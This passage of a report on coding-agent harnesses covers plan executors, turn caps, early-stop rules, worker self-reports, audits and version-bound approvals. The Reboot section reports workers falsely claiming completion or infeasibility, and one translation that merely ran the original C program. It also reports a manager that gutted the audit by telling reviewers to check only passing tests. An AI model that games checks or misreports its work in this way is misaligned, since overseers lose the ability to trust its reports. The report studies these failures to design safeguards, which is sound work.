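- The predefined executor follows a complete plan without revising it.
- The sequential executor replans after each step.
- The hierarchical executor has an orchestrator split the task into subgoals and hand them to workers.
- The search executor carries out several plans and has a judge pick the best run.

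A router sends each task to the executor that matches the model's declared plan type. The results are the shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No plan | Plan as text | Routed to matching executor | Hierarchical for every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

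Giving the model the plan only as text in its context helped one of three models. Routing scored 5.5 to 13.1 points higher than the text plan. Enforcement alone explains part of that gain, since the predefined executor, which only holds the model to a fixed plan, scored 24.7% with Gemma and 30.3% with Qwen. With DeepSeek it scored 37.2%, barely more than the text plan, so DeepSeek's gain came mainly from how the hierarchical executor divides the work.

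That executor is a manager with workers, all running on the same model. It beat a single agent with each of the three models, which is further evidence against the idea that a manager must be more capable than its workers. The arrangements had the same execution limits but may have used different numbers of tokens.

The router did no better than using the hierarchical executor for every task. The models matched plan types to tasks no better than a random shuffle of the same choices would have. A developer could therefore pick one structure that suits coding and use any remaining budget for retries.

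Oota and colleagues also had a model grade plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3. The correlation between a plan's grade and the agent's success never exceeded 0.18, so the grades explained at most about 3% of the variation in outcomes. Most plans scored near the top, and this narrow range may have lowered the correlation. Plans for code may also be easier to judge. Still, the fact that a plan reads well is weak evidence that it will work.

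### When a plan does harm

SWE-agent, a research harness, gives its agents a standard plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it and validate the patch. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) varied that plan across 21,120 runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, using GPT-5 mini, two DeepSeek models and Devstral-small. One setting removed the plan, while others deleted a phase, added one, changed the order or repeated the plan every five steps.

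Each run's score is the geometric mean of three measures: the share of phases it covered, the share in the right order, and how far it stayed within the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits without testing covers two of the four phases. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for staying within the plan, or 0.63 overall. Scores were higher on the bugs that agents fixed, but this may be because easier bugs make the plan easier to follow.

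The settings that changed the plan give stronger evidence. Success fell when the agent had no plan, and fell further when it had a bad one. Deleting a phase lowered performance even when the agent usually skipped that phase. Adding sensible-looking phases early, such as running the existing tests before reading any code, could also lower performance. The periodic reminders kept the agent closer to the plan and raised success.

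Without instructions, an agent uses a workflow it learned in training, which may be incomplete but which the model can usually carry out. A poor plan diverts the agent from that workflow without offering a better one. The experiment used generic workflows, so it doesn't test a plan that names the wrong file. Such a plan is probably worse, because a worker that trusts it has less reason to look elsewhere, as happened when GPT-5-mini managed a copy of itself in ManagerWorker.

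A larger model does not necessarily write a much more useful plan. In experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues, a plan from the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder raised the 30-billion-parameter worker's score by 6.4 points, only slightly more than the 5.4 points the worker gained from its own plan.

Planning also works better when the harness requires it than when a prompt asks for it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested a prompt telling the model to plan what it needs to implement before coding, and got mixed results with three GPT models. *RigorBench* (2026) found that agents rarely write a plan unprompted. A harness that required a plan file before any edit raised the benchmark's planning score by 0.57 on average, though this is partly true by definition. Less predictably, the more disciplined agents often used fewer tokens overall, because they wasted fewer on failed attempts to recover from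 mistakes.

### Caps and progress checks

A plan doesn't say how long to keep trying, so harnesses also set limits. Most of these examples come from Barbaste and colleagues.

| Rule | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on turns or rounds | 100 turns in Gemini CLI, 90 in Hermes by default | Productive and stuck runs get the same allowance |
| Cap on delegation | Three subagents at once in Hermes, which by default can't start their own | A large job may need more |
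| Cap on time | Ten minutes for Gemini CLI's general-purpose subagent | A slow test suite can use it up |
| Cap on money | A price limit per session in Mistral Vibe | A cheap loop can run for a long time |
| Stop on lack of progress | Five patterns of repetition in OpenHands | The detector must recognise progress |

Products differ most in how they check progress. Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls and, after 30 turns, also has a model check progress periodically. OpenCode stops at three identical calls and lets the user decide whether the repetition is a mistake. Hermes can halt a run after eight identical failures, but that setting is off by default, so it only warns the model. Pi deliberately has no turn cap or loop detector.

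A cap also changes how a run should end. The harness in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes. Agents that couldn't see how many commands they had used tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing, so the harness now reports the count after every command. Hermes gives the model one final call to summarize its work when the budget runs out. This also helps a manager, because a partial patch with an accurate summary is more useful than no output.

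### What three more rounds buy

If each round of work has a 0.4 probability of success, independent of the others, a task succeeds within three rounds 78% of the time and within six rounds 95% of the time. Doubling the cap from three to six therefore adds 17 percentage points. It increases the average number of rounds per task by only 22%, from 1.96 to 2.38, because most tasks finish early.

Now suppose failures share a cause, such as a wrong diagnosis in the plan that every round inherits. Half the tasks have a sound plan and succeed in 80% of rounds, and the other half never succeed. A single round still succeeds 40% of the time on average. A cap of three rounds solves 49.6% of tasks, and a cap of six solves 50%. Raising the cap from three to six increases the average number of rounds per task from 2.1 to 3.6, which is 71% more work, and improves the success rate by less than half a percentage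 point.

To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know how often later rounds succeed on a task that has already failed, which the first round's success rate doesn't measure. If later rounds rarely succeed, a new diagnosis, a different model or a question to the user will help more than another round.

Low caps can also stop trials that would have succeeded. Half of the Quesma team's trials with six or more hand-offs succeeded, and a cap of five would have interrupted them. A rule based on progress could let productive trials continue, if the harness has a way to measure progress.

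### Stopping once the tests pass

Agents also do unnecessary work after they have succeeded. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks, then scored the patch at each step with the hidden tests. Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands on average after its own tests first passed. In mini-SWE-agent, that extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs, yet in at least 80% of them the agent submitted the patch it already had.

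The most promising rule stops a run once the agent's tests have passed twice on the same patch. Because the rule only ends a run early, Yang and colleagues could apply it to recorded runs and compare each one with a shortened version of itself. In 386 new runs, it saved 23% of the cost and lowered the resolve rate by 1.0 point. They had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but they couldn't rule out a larger one.

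The loss depends on three quantities, which multiply together:

Δ*Q* = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

Here Δ*Q* is the change in the resolve rate, *r* is the share of runs the rule stops, *u* is the share of those stopped runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and *δ* is the share of those changes that would repair the patch minus the share that would break it. For example, if the rule stops 80 of 100 runs, the agent might have gone on to change its patch in eight of them. If three of those changes would have repaired the patch and one would have broken it, stopping early loses a net two solutions.

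Qwen3.6-27B changed its patch after a pass in 40% of the stopped runs in SWE-agent and 10% in mini-SWE-agent, so stopping early lowered its score by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. A stop rule that works well in one harness may therefore work poorly in another, even with the same model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results.

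Stopping each run at the best moment, chosen with perfect knowledge of the hidden tests, could save 73% to 90% of the cost. About half of that saving would come from abandoning runs that never succeed, which no harness can reliably identify in advance. Telling the agent in its prompt to stop, or asking it whether it had finished, did not work well.

### Workers that misreport their progress

A harness that relies on the worker's own account of whether the task is done can stop too early or too late. In an extreme example from Jarmak, a model submitted work in every trial but had solved the task in only 44% of them.

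The most complete attempt to manage unreliable reports is Reboot, which Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*. Reboot translates C programs into safe Rust, the part of Rust that rules out many memory errors. Interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language, are hard to translate because one feature can be spread over many files. Every agent in Reboot, including the manager, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

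Reboot first strips features from the C program, one or a few at a time, until a minimal version remains. For a JavaScript interpreter called mujs, that version could only print text. Workers translate the minimal version to Rust and then restore the features in stages. Each stage is a working program with its own tests, so a computer can check every milestone in the plan.

After each attempt, the worker reports one of five statuses. Wang and colleagues' fault table pairs each report with what may really have happened.

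| Worker reports | What may be true | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | It is stuck, it is unwilling to continue, or it keeps reporting the same block | Suggest a next step; escalate if it repeats |
| More work needed | Tests are improving, nothing has changed, or it is in a loop | Continue if improving; otherwise redirect or escalate |
| Done | The work is complete, or it isn't | Run the independent check; escalate if the worker keeps ignoring complaints |
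| Infeasible | No solution exists, or the worker missed one | Always escalate |
| Error | The agent crashed, hung or returned malformed output | Resume, restart or escalate |

Two other agents carry out the independent check. A validator runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as hard-coded answers. A code reviewer then looks for unsafe code and verifies the validator's findings. The manager supplies the feedback by comparing the latest report with earlier ones. It can read the code but not change it. A simple program rejects any instruction that would skip a required step, such as finishing before the review.

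When a worker added regular expressions to mujs, the number of passing tests rose from 122 of 168 to 129, then 143, 150 and finally 168. The manager let the worker continue because each attempt made progress. A cap of three attempts would have stopped it at 143. The worker then reported that it was done, but the reviewer found 11 compiler warnings and the manager sent the worker back to fix them.

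On another program, picoc, a worker falsely declared that removing the remaining unsafe code was infeasible. The user overruled it and suggested another approach. The worker then repeatedly claimed to have finished while unsafe code remained, until the manager detected the loop and escalated.

The manager normally escalated a problem after 5 to 10 rounds without progress. Across six programs, it escalated 125 problems, and another agent resolved 96 of them, including requests to reset an iteration limit. The other 29 went to a person, who typically spent about five minutes on each. In some of those cases, the person told the manager to ignore the round limit as long as the work was progressing.

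### Perfect scores on the visible tests

Reboot fully translated all six interpreters, and each translation passed every test the system had been given. Wang and colleagues then ran tests that the agents had never seen.

| Program | Lines of C | Tests provided | Unseen tests passed | Cost | User interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 100% | 91.8% | $950 | 8 |
| awk | 6,332 | 100% | 78.8% | $714 | 1 |
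| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 100% | 78.6% | $463 | 1 |
| mujs | 17,090 | 100% | 74.8% | $958 | 4 |
| picoc | 8,486 | 100% | 69.5% | $971 | 4 |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 100% | 61.6% | $1,782 | 11 |

Keeping agents on course for 28 to 90 hours with so little help is impressive, but the two columns of test results differ greatly. The independent check caught false claims about the tests it had but couldn't detect faults in behaviour those tests didn't cover. A developer who trusted the perfect score would have shipped many bugs.

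Wang and colleagues also ran the system without the staged features, so it had to translate each program whole. The five translations that finished still passed at least 99% of the provided tests, but they scored 6 to 20 points lower on the unseen ones. On a public JavaScript test suite, the mujs translation's score fell from 83.9% to 35.9%. Each result comes from a single run, but scores on the unseen tests fell for all five programs.

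The sixth program, pocketpy, failed twice without the stages. On the first attempt, the worker's translation just ran the original C program. The system caught this, and the manager later declared the task too complex and gave up. Wang and colleagues then removed its option to give up. On the second attempt, the manager told the validator and reviewer to check only the tests that already passed. It called every agent in the required order, so the program enforcing that order detected no violation. A fresh manager that repeated the process as a safeguard did the same.

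A harness can therefore require an audit and still get one that checks nothing if the manager writes the auditor's instructions. Fixed instructions, or a test program that runs outside the agents' control, would prevent this. No manager took this shortcut in the staged runs, so smaller stages seem to have made it less likely.

### Approval that expires when the code changes

An audit can also go out of date, even if the reviewer did it honestly. If a reviewer approves the profile-page patch and the worker then edits the settings page, the approval still appears on the proposed change, but nobody has reviewed the settings-page edit.

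In Pang and colleagues' system, an approval is a record of the approver, the permitted action, the target, the scope and the exact version of the code or plan. Any new version cancels the approval. Each piece of evidence, such as a test result, also applies to only one version. The system may take the next step only if the approval and all the required evidence match the current version.

The evidence should come from a source other than the agent that did the work. When an agent asks a server to install a new release, for instance, a reply of "success" may mean only that the server accepted the request. Pang and colleagues' release agent must separately confirm that the new version is running and responding, and that its logs show no serious errors.

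Five agents at MewDesign plan, build, review, release to a test environment and reconcile the records. Each one reads the current state from GitHub instead of being briefed by another agent, so a planner's summary can't replace the source material. The planner can't approve its own plan, and only a person can release to customers.

An audit in July 2026 covered 50 records from less than three days of work. Five changes reached the final check before the test environment, and the system let three through and stopped two. In one case, new code arrived after a change had passed, which cancelled the approval and the test evidence. About an hour later, the reviewing agent refused to use the automated checks on the replacement because they still referred to an older state of the project.

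That episode shows the rule working once. Pang and colleagues were studying their own product and had no comparison group, so they don't claim that the system made development faster or safer. Some prohibitions exist only as written instructions, which an agent could ignore, and the code can still change between the check and the action.

### Which measures researchers have removed

The best evidence for a safeguard comes from testing agents without it. Liu and colleagues removed the written workflow, Oota and colleagues compared enforced plans with plans given only as text, and Wang and colleagues removed the staged milestones. In all three studies, the agents generally did worse without the safeguard. A similar test of Yang and colleagues' early-stop rule confirmed the saving but left the rule's effect on quality uncertain.

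Nobody has published a comparable test of version-bound approval or of Reboot's fault table, independent check or feedback. The caps and loop detectors in commercial harnesses and the round limits in ManagerWorker also rest on their makers' experience. Some of these would be expensive to test. A single Reboot translation costs up to $1,782, and feedback changes everything the worker does afterwards, so each comparison needs new runs.

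Caps and loop detectors are much easier to study because they only end a run. A company could apply Yang and colleagues' method to its own recorded runs by scoring the patch that existed when each possible limit would have ended the run. This would show how many solutions each limit would have lost and how much it would have saved.
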